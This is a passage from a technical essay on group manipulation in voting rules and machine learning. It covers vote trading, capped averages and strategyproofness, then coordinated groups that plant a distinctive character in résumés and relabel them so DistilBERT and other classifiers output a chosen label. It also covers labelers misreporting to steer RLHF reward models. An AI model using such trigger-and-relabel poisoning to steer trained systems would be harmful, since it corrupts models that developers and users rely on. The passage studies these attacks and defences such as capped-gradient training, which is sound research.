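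This definition and coalition-proofness classify the two main examples differently. If A and B vote honestly on the two motions, their votes cancel out and C decides both. In one of their worst cases, both motions fail and each gets −2. If A and B instead vote yes on both motions, each gets 2 whatever C does. The vote trade is therefore an obvious manipulation, although neither would want to keep it.

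The overbid in the Clarke mechanism has the opposite properties, since it is self-enforcing but not obvious. Honest reports give A and B a best case of 1 each and a worst case of 0. If both report 11, their best case is no better, and if C reports −22, the project goes ahead, and each pays 11 and ends up at −10. The overbid benefits the pair only if they know roughly what C will report.

Doi and colleagues mention two independent papers from 2026 that use other definitions. In one, each member judges the best and worst cases by her own preferences alone. In the other, a single member knows what the rest of a fixed group will do.

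### Coalitions in disclosure games

Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, apply coalition-proofness to a sender who decides which evidence to reveal. A coalition here is a set of situations the sender might be in, not a set of people. She can announce that she would act in a certain way in exactly those situations. An equilibrium is not coalition-proof if such an announcement would be credible and would benefit her in every one of them.

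In their example, a centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing government would suit the times, which are equally likely. He can reveal this or stay silent. The voter gets 1 from electing the challenger who suits the times, 0 from electing the other challenger and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. In some equilibria, the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one side, so the incumbent always loses. But he could announce that he would stay silent in either case. The voter would then learn nothing from his silence, and she would keep him for a sure 0.9 instead of an even chance of 1 or 0. Only the equilibrium in which he stays silent and wins is coalition-proof.

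The test does not always favour the sender. In a second example, she would get about 0.71 if she never revealed anything. But when her news is good, she reveals it and gets 1. Silence then signals bad news and gives her 0, so she averages only 0.5. Gieczewski and Titova show that coalition-proof equilibria may not exist, and they give conditions on the evidence and the payoffs that guarantee one.

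### When a pact can be made binding

The main objection to coalition-proofness is that people can often bind themselves to agreements. A gains 2 by breaking her pact with B, so she will keep it if cheating means forfeiting a deposit of slightly more than 2. The pact is then a real threat, and weak group strategyproofness is again the right test.

Repeated dealings can have the same effect without a contract. Suppose that after each vote there is some chance $\delta$ that A and B face another pair of motions like the first, and that both vote honestly for good once either has cheated. If A keeps the pact, she gets 2 every time. If she cheats, she gets 4 once and −2 from then on. Keeping it is at least as good if

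$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ \ge\ 4 - \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

A one-in-three chance of meeting again is thus enough to sustain the trade.

Moreno and Wooders kept the players in their experiment anonymous because, if the players had known each other's identities, breaking a promise would have had consequences and they might have made credible promises to pay each other. The experiment also avoided repeated play, because it would have changed the players' incentives and the theory did not yet cover it.

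A partner must also be able to find out who cheated. In a committee of three, the result reveals this, since only A's vote can have defeated the second motion. In the assembly of 101, a secret ballot hides which members of a pact defected, and it lets the median voter who took a bribe report her true peak and keep the money. Recorded votes remove this protection. Moreno and Wooders describe a coalition as hiring a mediator who recommends an action to each member, and each member remains free to ignore the advice. If the mediator is instead a program that casts the members' ballots for them, no member can defect.

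Issue-by-issue majority is therefore much less vulnerable to vote trading when strangers vote once by secret ballot than in a standing legislature with recorded votes, where members can reward and punish one another for years.

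## Caps on individual influence when a group acts together

A designer who cannot stop people from making pacts can still limit what a pact achieves, by capping the effect of each person's report on the result. The simplest rule of this kind is the **capped average**. Each person reports a number, the rule moves any report outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range, and the result is the mean. For a range from 0 to 1,

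$$f(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{1, \max\{0, r_i\}\}.$$

Changing one report moves the result by at most $1/n$, however extreme the report is. With 1,000 people, one person can move the result by at most 0.001, and a group of 100 by at most 0.1. The group reaches this limit only if its members' honest reports are all at one end of the range and they all switch to the other end. If all 100 members want 0.8 but report 1, the result rises by only 0.02.

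The cap applies to reports, so someone who manages to file ten reports has ten times the influence.

A narrower range limits groups further but also reduces the influence of honest opinions. If the rule moves all reports into the range from 0.3 to 0.7, a group of 100 among 1,000 people can shift the result by at most 0.04, but if everybody wants 0.9, the result is only 0.7.

### The capped average and the median

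A group can move the median only a limited number of places along the ordered list of reports, and it can move the capped average only a limited distance. Which of the two moves further depends on how the reports are spread. The table compares the largest shifts possible with reports from 1,001 people.

| Honest reports of 1,001 people | Most that one person can move the median | Most that 100 people can move the median | Most that 100 people can move the capped average |
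|---|---|---|---|
| evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 501 people at 0.2 and 500 at 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 301 people at 0.5, 350 at 0 and 350 at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Nobody with single-peaked preferences gains by misreporting under the median, but under the capped average almost everyone gains a little by exaggerating.

Suppose five people with peaks at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 use the capped average on a scale from 0 to 10. Honest reports give 5.4. If they all adjust their reports until nobody can gain by changing their own, the people at 2 and 3 report 0, the people at 8 and 9 report 10, and the person at 5 reports 5. The result is 5, the same as under the median with phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8. No group can then gain by changing its reports together. Everyone who wants a higher result already reports 10, so only someone who would be worse off could raise it, and the same holds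 for lowering it. Exaggeration under this rule therefore mainly hurts people who stay honest while others exaggerate, and the cap limits how much they lose.

### A cap on influence and a cap on gain

A designer can promise a limit on how far one person can move the result, or a limit on how much one person can gain by misreporting. The second promise is **epsilon-strategyproofness**. If $u_i$ is the value of the result to person $i$, it requires that for every person, profile and misreport,

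$$u_i\big(f(R'_i, R_{-i})\big) \ \le \ u_i\big(f(R_i, R_{-i})\big) + \varepsilon.$$

The two promises sound alike, but they protect against groups to very different degrees.

If each person can move the result by at most $c$ by changing their report, then a group of $k$ people can move it by at most $kc$, because their joint change can be made one report at a time. This bound holds whatever the members want. It also limits what they gain. If nobody's value changes by more than 1 for each unit that the result moves, no member can gain more than $kc$, which is $k/n$ under the capped average.

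A cap on gain adds up in the same way only if the members have the same preferences. Suppose all $k$ members share the value function $u$. Start from honest reports, let the members switch to the agreed misreports one at a time, and call the results $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_k$. Epsilon-strategyproofness holds whatever the others report, so it applies at every step, even after some members have already switched:

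$$u(z_1) \le u(z_0) + \varepsilon, \quad u(z_2) \le u(z_1) + \varepsilon, \quad \dots, \quad u(z_k) \le u(z_{k-1}) + \varepsilon.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $u(z_k) \le u(z_0) + k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this argument shows that groups of like-minded voters cannot gain by manipulating Lederer's rules.

If the members have different preferences, each step limits only the gain of the person who switches, not how much the switch helps the others. That help can be large, as the vote trade between A and B under issue-by-issue majority shows. No individual gains by lying under this rule, so $\varepsilon = 0$, yet the trade benefits both A and B.

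| Step | Result | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | $(-1,-1)$ | | |
| A switches to yes on both issues | $(-1,1)$ | −2 | +6 |
| B switches to yes on both issues | $(1,1)$ | +6 | −2 |
| Total | | +4 | +4 |

The bound $k\varepsilon$ would be 0, but A and B each gain 4. If their utilities were all 100 times as large, they would each gain 400 and $\varepsilon$ would still be 0. So no multiple of $\varepsilon$ limits what a mixed group can gain.

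A weaker bound holds if any two members' values differ by at most $d$ at every outcome. A switch that raises the switcher's value by at most $\varepsilon$ then raises any other member's value by at most $\varepsilon + 2d$, so nobody in a group of $k$ can gain more than $k\varepsilon + 2(k-1)d$. For A and B, $d$ is 8, so the bound is 16.

A cap on influence does limit the trade. Suppose the two issues are settings that can take any value from −1 to 1, and the rule averages the reports on each. People value the result as before, so A still wants $x$ as high and $y$ as low as possible, and again no individual gains by lying. In the assembly of 101, let 11 voters of type A and 11 of type B report 1 on both settings. Each average rises by $22/101$, and each of the 22 gains

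$$3 \cdot \tfrac{22}{101} - \tfrac{22}{101} = \tfrac{44}{101} \approx 0.44.$$

Under majority voting, each of them gained 4 from the same pact. Both rules have $\varepsilon = 0$, but only the averaging rule has a small cap on influence. However, averaging requires the group to accept intermediate settings, which may be impossible for a question such as whether to close a street.

### Groups that edit training data

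Many machine learning systems learn from data that their users supply, so a group of users can try to steer a system by coordinating changes to that data. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. Most experiments use a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The group puts a distinctive mark in its examples and gives them the label it wants. It succeeds to the extent that the trained model assigns this label to new inputs with the same mark.

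*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work with experiments on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. A language model learned to tag each résumé with skills from a list of ten. In more than two thousand training runs, groups succeeded almost every time by changing fewer than 100 résumés and their labels. When members could change only the text, they needed to change a few hundred.

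In a capped average of 30,000 reports, 100 people could move the result by at most 0.0033. The résumé groups had far more influence because a classifier makes a separate decision for each kind of input. Hardt and colleagues chose a mark that appeared in no other résumé, so almost all the evidence about it came from the group. A group's small share of the data therefore does not limit its influence on rare inputs.

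### When two groups act at once

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2023 study of one group acting alone by adding a second group. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 20,000 résumés to predict one of ten jobs. Each group inserted a particular character every 20 words in its résumés and relabelled them with its target job. Groups that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone could drop to nearly 25% when a second group also acted.

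Groups with different targets were less successful when they used the same character. Groups with the same target but different characters had no noticeable loss. The results were surprising when both the characters and the targets differed. In one pair of groups, both characters were new to the model, and the software that splits text into units treated them as identical. The groups were therefore unknowingly competing over one mark, and one needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. When the two characters did occur occasionally in other résumés, the second group's presence helped the first if both groups were small.

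Karan and colleagues also tested a film recommender, with groups of 10, 20 or 50 users who gave ten chosen films the highest or lowest score. The 1-to-5 rating scale caps each report. Two groups helped each other when both promoted films or both demoted them. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though they were drawn from users with very different tastes. The size of a group mattered more than how similar its members were.

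The effect also depends on the model. In a test with logistic regression, a simple linear method, a group wanted people in one occupation to be classed as high earners. Everyone in that occupation, about 12.5% of the data, took part, and the share classed as high earners rose from about 10% to at most 15%.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, explain such results by comparing, for each marked input, the group's examples with all others that look the same but have another label. The group succeeds if its examples outweigh those with the strongest rival label by a sufficient margin. In effect, a plurality vote among the examples at each point determines the classifier's label there. Other groups may add to a group's votes, vote elsewhere or vote against it.

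If several groups of equal size attach the same label to the same mark, they count as one group of their combined size. If they use unrelated marks, each counts only at its own size, so three groups with 10% of the data each do no better than a single group with 10%. If they attach different labels to the same mark, the theory does not guarantee success for any of them.

Battiloro and colleagues then trained models on census records of 877,909 people in twelve US states to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. Together, two groups edited 30% of the records. The first fixed nine of the ten features at chosen values and labelled its records as high earners. The table shows how often each group succeeded when the platform trained gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. In the last column, the second group's mark does not fix marital status, so only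 some of its records clash with the first group's.

| Share of the data (group 1, group 2) | Same mark, same label | Same mark, opposite labels | Partly overlapping marks, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, 24% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| 10.5%, 19.5% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 48%, 76% |
| 15%, 15% | 100%, 100% | 52%, 48% | 100%, 46% |
| 19.5%, 10.5% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 46% |
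| 24%, 6% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 46% |

When the marks coincide and the labels are opposite, the larger group wins everything. The even split is probably less of a compromise than it looks, because the shared mark leaves sex free and so covers two points, and the figures are consistent with each group winning one of them. When the marks partly overlap, the second group keeps the uncontested points, even with only 6% of the data.

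The results on synthetic data were similar. The success of gradient-boosted trees never fell below the theoretical guarantee. The success of logistic regression fell below it in two of 30 cases, where a linear model could not represent the pattern.

### Training with a cap on each example

Developers can build a cap into training. Each step of ordinary training computes how the model should change to fit each example in a batch, then averages these changes. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) study a method that first shrinks any change longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$, then averages the changes and adds random noise. Replacing one example in a batch of size $B$ therefore moves the average by at most $2C/B$.

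The method is meant to protect privacy and satisfies **differential privacy**, which means that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor $e^{\lambda}$, apart from a small allowance. Papers on privacy usually write $\varepsilon$ for $\lambda$, and a smaller value means stricter privacy. The chain argument applies here too, and it covers mixed groups because the definition does not depend on preferences. Leaving the allowance aside, replacing $k$ records changes a probability by at most a factor $e^{k\lambda}$. This guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be useful as $k$ grows. Even with $\lambda = 1$, the strictest setting that Solanki and colleagues tried, the bound allows ten people to change a probability by a factor of about 22,000.

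In practice, the method hindered groups more than this worst case suggests. Solanki and colleagues trained models on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank marketing records, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 15. On all four, a group needed a larger share of the data to succeed almost every time when privacy was stricter. Their theory suggests that lowering the threshold $C$ has opposite effects, because it weakens the group's pull but also reduces the noise, which is proportional to $C$.

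A firm could not use the method to block group influence, because settings strict enough to prevent significant influence made its model uncompetitive. Solanki and colleagues point out that weak privacy exposes group members to identification, so a group may prefer a moderate level of privacy even though it then needs more members.

### From classifiers to assistants

These experiments test classifiers, which pick from a fixed list, and count success only on inputs that carry the group's mark. A general assistant instead writes open-ended answers to any request, and different bounds apply if it learns from human feedback. Karan and colleagues did not test large language models, but they expect similar interactions there because earlier work suggests that more complex models are easier to influence with little data.

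The groups were also simulated. Researchers edited the records and every member followed the plan, whereas real groups have to recruit people and tell them what to do. Experiments in *Sync or Sink* (2025) show that members' mistakes weaken a group, especially mistakes in the labels, so a small, well-coordinated group may do better than a larger, careless one.

Each simulated group also had a single goal, so the experiments measure the influence of like-minded people. They do not test a trade like the one between A and B, in which members give way on one question to win on another.

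## Training one AI model on many people's preferences

Developers train general assistants partly on people's opinions of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. From many such comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then trains the assistant to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a labeler prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

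$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. Labelers disagree, so this procedure also settles whose preferences the assistant follows. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe it as an implicit form of voting.

The implicit voting rule is the Borda count. If labelers compare every pair of responses equally often, the scores rank the responses by how many comparisons they win, as Borda's points do. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits this finding to a 2024 paper by Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors.

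A labeler can therefore help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than she believes it deserves. Suppose three labelers each compare every pair among the responses a, b, c and d. The first two rank them a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, c, d, a. Response b wins 7 comparisons, a wins 6, c wins 4 and d wins 1, so the assistant learns to produce b. If the first labeler claims that b is worse than c and d, b wins only 5 comparisons. Response a still wins 6, so the assistant learns to produce a instead.

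### One labeler against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who misreport to steer the assistant towards their own preferences. The paper represents a response by a list of $d$ features, which might measure how formal or how cautious it is. Labeler $i$ has a weight for each feature, listed in $\theta_i$, and her value for a response is the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest average value across the $k$ labelers.

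A single labeler can manipulate two recent methods for training on diverse labelers' preferences. *Pessimistic Social Welfare* cautiously maximises the sum of the labelers' estimated values, and *MaxMin-RLHF* maximises the value of the worst-off labeler. Suppose response a has features $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and response b has $(\tfrac34, 0)$. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. The total value is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so *Pessimistic Social Welfare* chooses a. If labeler 1 claims to dislike the second feature and reports $(1, -1)$, the reported weights add up to $(1, 0)$. The method then chooses b, and labeler 1's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

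The damage can be much greater. Suppose labeler 1 cares only about the second of three features, with a weight of 1, while the others care only about the first, with weights that add up to 1. Response a has features $(0.9999, 0, 0)$ and response b has $(0, 0.01, 0.99995)$. Nobody cares about the third feature, but labeler 1 can claim to give it a weight of 1. This makes b appear slightly better than a, and the true total value drops from 0.9999 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to prove that one labeler can destroy almost all the value under Pessimistic Social Welfare. They do not prove it for every existing method.

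They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value, however many comparisons it uses. Suppose there is a single request with several possible responses, each with its own feature. Labelers can then rank the responses in any order, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that does not use chance either has a dictator or can only ever choose from at most two of the responses. Suppose the dictator values one response at 1 and a second at almost 1, while everybody else values the first at 0 and the second at 1. The dictator gets the first response, worth 1 in total, although the second is worth almost $k$. With 100 labelers, that is about 1% of the possible value.

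Lotteries do not raise the limit. In the case used for the proof, every labeler has a different favourite, and all of them like the same second choice almost as much. Following one labeler chosen at random then achieves only about $1/k$ of the possible value. So the worst case for an honest group is also one where the group gains a great deal by lying together, as the ten people could by all naming their shared second choice.

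### The pessimistic median

The proof depends on labelers being able to rank responses in any order, so Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a setting where labelers cannot do this. They assume the developer can set each feature independently of the others. Averaged over requests, the features an assistant can have then fill a box, for example every combination of values from −1 to 1. A labeler wants a feature at 1 if their weight on it is positive and at −1 if it is negative, whatever the values of the other features, so labelers' preferences are separable.

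Their method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has five steps.

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make her answers most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around the estimate that very probably contains the weights she reported. With $n$ comparisons per labeler, its size shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.
3. Choose one point from every labeler's region and take the median weight on each feature. Repeat this for all possible choices to get a set of possible medians.
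4. For each way the assistant could behave, calculate its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the behaviour for which this worst-case value is highest.

Suppose there is only one feature, and its median weight could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1. The method then sets the feature to 1. If the median could instead lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.3, any setting other than 0 might do harm, so the method sets the feature to 0.

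With unlimited comparisons, every region shrinks to a point and only the sign of each median matters. For an odd number of labelers, the median weight is positive exactly when most of the weights are positive. The method then becomes issue-by-issue majority, with one issue for each feature, and no individual can gain by lying.

With limited data, a labeler can gain a little. If her weight on a feature is small and positive, the estimate may come out negative by chance, and she can guard against this by exaggerating. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, her gain from misreporting is at most

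$$c \, \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is larger when her comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the assistant could behave. She cannot influence $\kappa_i$, which depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The method is thus epsilon-strategyproof with high probability, for an epsilon that shrinks as the data grow.

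Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how far the result falls short of the best possible average value. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best behaviour, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The second term grows with the number of labelers, so if that number doubles, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant. The first term is the gap between the median and mean weights. The proof assumes that the labelers' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, but this assumption does not guarantee that the gap closes. Suppose a third of the labelers give a feature a weight of 3 and the rest give it −1. The mean is 1/3, so the feature should be at 1, yet in a large population the median is almost surely −1. The loss therefore vanishes in large populations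 only if the median and mean weights roughly agree, as they do when opinions are spread symmetrically.

The assumption about the box also matters for honest reporting. Suppose the assistant can offer either one unit of the first feature or one unit of the second, and the method picks the feature with the larger median weight. Three labelers have weights $(2, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 2.5)$. The medians are 2 and 2.5, so the second feature wins. If the first labeler reports $(10, 1)$, the first median rises to 3 and the method picks the first feature, which she values twice as much as the second.

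All these guarantees concern a single labeler who misreports while everyone else's data stay fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their work with methods that tolerate a limited share of corrupted comparisons. Those methods could also handle a group that supplies no more than that share, but they limit the damage from its lies rather than its incentive to lie.

### Choosing a point in a space of impacts

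Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start where the estimation ends. They suppose that the developer already has everyone's reported weights and ask how to combine them. A query $z$ offers the model two responses, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between their features. Let $p_z$ be the probability that the model gives the first response. The model's **impact** is

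$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\alpha_z\big],$$

an average over the queries that the model will face. The welfare of person $n$, compared with a model that answers at random, is the weighted sum $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everybody, even if they answer individual queries differently.

The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, symmetric around zero. For example, if there are two equally common queries with $\alpha_1 = (4, 0)$ and $\alpha_2 = (0, 4)$, the possible impacts fill the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. Choosing a model means choosing a point in this shape, and each person wants that point to be as far as possible in the direction of her own weights.

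In **voting by query**, everyone votes for their preferred response to each query, and a fixed rule turns the votes into a probability for each response. An extra vote for a response never lowers its probability, and a unanimous vote decides the query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such mechanism is strategyproof. Welfare is a sum over queries, so the argument for issue-by-issue majority applies to each query. The rule ignores how strongly people feel, so nobody can gain by exaggerating.

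Random dictatorship is the special case in which the probability of a response equals its share of the votes, which may have unequal weights. Developers can train one model instead of holding a lottery or training a separate model for each person. If one person has a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, the model can give the first person's answer 70% of the time when they disagree on a query. When there are more queries than features, one model may not be able to match the lottery on every query, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it can match the lottery's average impact, either exactly or as closely as the developer wants.

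They also show when ordinary training rewards exaggeration. They consider a model that gives each response with the probability it learned from pooled comparisons, rather than always giving the highest-scoring one. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, this model amounts to voting by query, so no labeler can gain by lying on her own. But suppose that labelers choose with some noise, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and that one of ten equally weighted labelers would honestly choose a certain response 73% of the time. By always choosing it, she can raise the model's probability of giving it by up to 2.7 percentage points. She has no best report, because exaggerating more always gains her a little more.

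Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people feel strongly about something and most others weakly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. It lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four cases. But in the data on language models, which cover 2,387 people, it left some of them worse off than random answers would.

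To protect such people, a developer can set a floor on everyone's welfare and maximise the total subject to it. But people can then gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose a single setting runs from −1 to 1, and each person's welfare is their weight times the setting. A has a weight of 1, B has a weight of −3, and the floor is −0.5. The setting that maximises the total within the floor is −0.5. If A claims a weight of 2, the setting cannot go below −0.25, which she prefers.

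### Limiting the share of a group

Kim and colleagues treat a whole group as a single player. A group consists of everybody with the same favourite response, and its share of the population is $w_i$. Under random dictatorship, each favourite would win with probability $w_i$, but the developer cannot work out these shares from pairwise comparisons, since different populations can produce the same comparisons. The comparisons do give an upper limit. People whose favourite is response $i$ choose it over every rival, so their share cannot exceed the response's worst result in any one-to-one contest, $u_i$. The method gives each response a probability in proportion to this limit:

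$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

For example, in the earlier electorate of 100 people, 40 rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them B, A, C, and 25 rank them C, B, A. Option A's worst head-to-head result is 40%, against B. The worst results of B and C are 60% and 25%. Dividing each by their total, 125%, gives A a winning probability of 0.32, B 0.48 and C 0.20. Each option's probability is at least $1/1.25$, or 80%, of the share of people who rank it first.

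Now suppose A's 40 supporters all claim to like B least. B's worst result falls to 35%, and the probabilities become 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Kim and colleagues prove that a group acting alone can never raise the probability of its favourite above

$$\frac{u_i}{u_i + 1 - w_i} \ \le \ \frac{1 + w_i}{2}.$$

Here the tighter limit is 0.40, which the group reaches. The looser one is 0.70.

The limit applies to the probability of the group's favourite, not to the group's gain. In the example, C, which A's supporters like least, also becomes more likely. If they value A at 1, B at $v$ and C at 0, they gain 0.08 from A and lose $0.13v$ from B. The lie benefits them only if $v$ is below about 0.62.

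In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group's manipulation raised the probability of its favourite by 0.061 on average under standard RLHF. Under a version of the new method, the increase was 0.0009. In exchange for this protection, the method often chooses responses that most people do not prefer. Its choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that lets a developer move gradually between resisting manipulation and following majority preference, but they prove that no method can both guarantee every group a share in proportion to its size and always choose an option that beats all others head to head.

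### What two labelers can do together

The calculations in this part do not come from the three papers. They apply the vote trade between A and B to each of the methods. Suppose the assistant has two features, each from −1 to 1, and three labelers have the weights

$$A: (3, -1), \qquad B: (-1, 3), \qquad C: (-1, -1).$$

With ample data, the pessimistic median finds a median weight of −1 on both features and sets both to −1. If A and B both answer every comparison as if their weights were $(3, 3)$, both medians become 3, and the method sets both features to 1. A's and B's utilities each rise from −2 to 2. With more comparisons, the gain available to one labeler who misreports alone shrinks towards zero, but A and B can still gain 4 each by misreporting together.

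The table compares the methods, with averages for the two that use chance. In the last method, the labelers rank the four combinations of −1 and 1, and in the pact, A and B move $(1, 1)$ to the top of their rankings.

| Method | Value to A and to B if all are honest | Value to each under the pact | Value to A if she alone breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median with ample data, or a majority vote on each query | −2 | 2 | 4 |
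| Random dictatorship with equal chances | −0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Population-proportional method | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

A and B both gain by misreporting under every method, so none of the methods is even weakly group strategyproof. The gain is smallest under the population-proportional method, but that method also gives poor results when reports are honest. All four combinations get one third in their worst one-to-one comparison, so the method chooses among them at random.

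The last column shows that A does better by breaking the pact under the first two methods, as she must under a strategyproof mechanism, but worse under the population-proportional method. Under that method, if she returns to her honest ranking, only B ranks $(1, 1)$ above $(1, -1)$, so the worst result of $(1, 1)$ falls from two thirds to one third, and all four combinations are equally likely again. No other ranking gives her more than 0.4 while B keeps the pact, and the same holds for B. The pact is therefore self-enforcing, and honest reporting is not coalition-proof.

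Maximising the sum of reported values does not help either. The three labelers' weights add up to 1 on both features, so this method would choose $(1, 1)$ without any pact. C could then get $(-1, -1)$ on her own by reporting $(-3, -3)$.

As with ranked options, unequal chances do not protect random dictatorship from coalitions. If A's chance of being chosen is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, A would trade only if one query mattered to her more than nine times as much as the other. But this is always possible if people may put any weights on the features.

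Random dictatorship does limit the size of the gain, by as much as averaging does in the assembly of 101, but the limit depends on who labels what. In the strategyproof version of ordinary training, a labeler's weight on a query is her share of the labels on that query, not of all labels. If only five people label medical questions, three who agree control 60% of the result on those questions, even if there are 10,000 labelers overall. The groups that steered the résumé classifier had a similar advantage because almost nobody else's data carried their mark.

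Developers could also test a method by simulation. An and Du suggest measuring how often coalitions of limited size manage to manipulate a learned voting rule, and training the rule on examples of manipulation to make this rarer. They warn that such tests can make a rule look safer than it is. In learned auctions, for example, the search for a bidder's best lie sometimes misses it. Searching for a coalition's best lie is harder still, because the search has to cover every combination of the members' reports.

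### What carries over to a shared model

The median rule applies directly if people vote on one ordered setting, such as how long an assistant's answers should be by default. If everyone has single-peaked preferences over that setting, asking each person for their ideal length and taking the median is strongly group strategyproof.

The methods based on weighted features do not give this result by themselves. Someone with a positive weight on length wants answers as long as possible, so the median of the weights settles only which end of the scale wins. A preference for a medium length $p$ fits the formula if there is a second feature for the square of the length, since

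$$-(x - p)^2 = 2px - x^2 - p^2.$$

A developer cannot set the length and its square independently, so the box assumption fails. Asking people for their peaks directly avoids the problem.

The guarantee also covers only one setting at a time, because people voting on both length and caution can trade votes on one for votes on the other. A developer could limit this by fixing all but one setting in advance, but would then be deciding those settings without a vote.

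A majority vote between two finished versions of a model is still weakly group strategyproof, although a coalition could easily recruit users who do not care which version they get. This guarantee does not extend to the thousands of pairwise comparisons used in training on human feedback, because people can trade votes across them.

Cost-sharing mechanisms do not apply here, because a developer cannot exclude anyone from a shared behaviour. If each user chooses her own settings, her choice affects only herself, so she has no reason to lie about her preferences. This works for the tone of an answer but not for decisions such as who should get a kidney.

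Payments without exclusion are no more promising. Some proposals pay labelers for honest feedback, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many applications. If a proposal uses Groves payments and always chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, two labelers who share their money can manipulate it, as Bennett and Conn showed for public projects.

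A pact between two labelers fails under voting by query, random dictatorship, and the pessimistic median with ample data if each labeler answers alone and neither can check the other's answers. Keeping answers secret therefore helps a developer as a secret ballot helps a committee, although pacts with more votes than they need may still survive. Secrecy does not stop a single operator who controls many accounts, because that operator does not need to trust anyone. The developer therefore also has to make sure that each account belongs to a different person.
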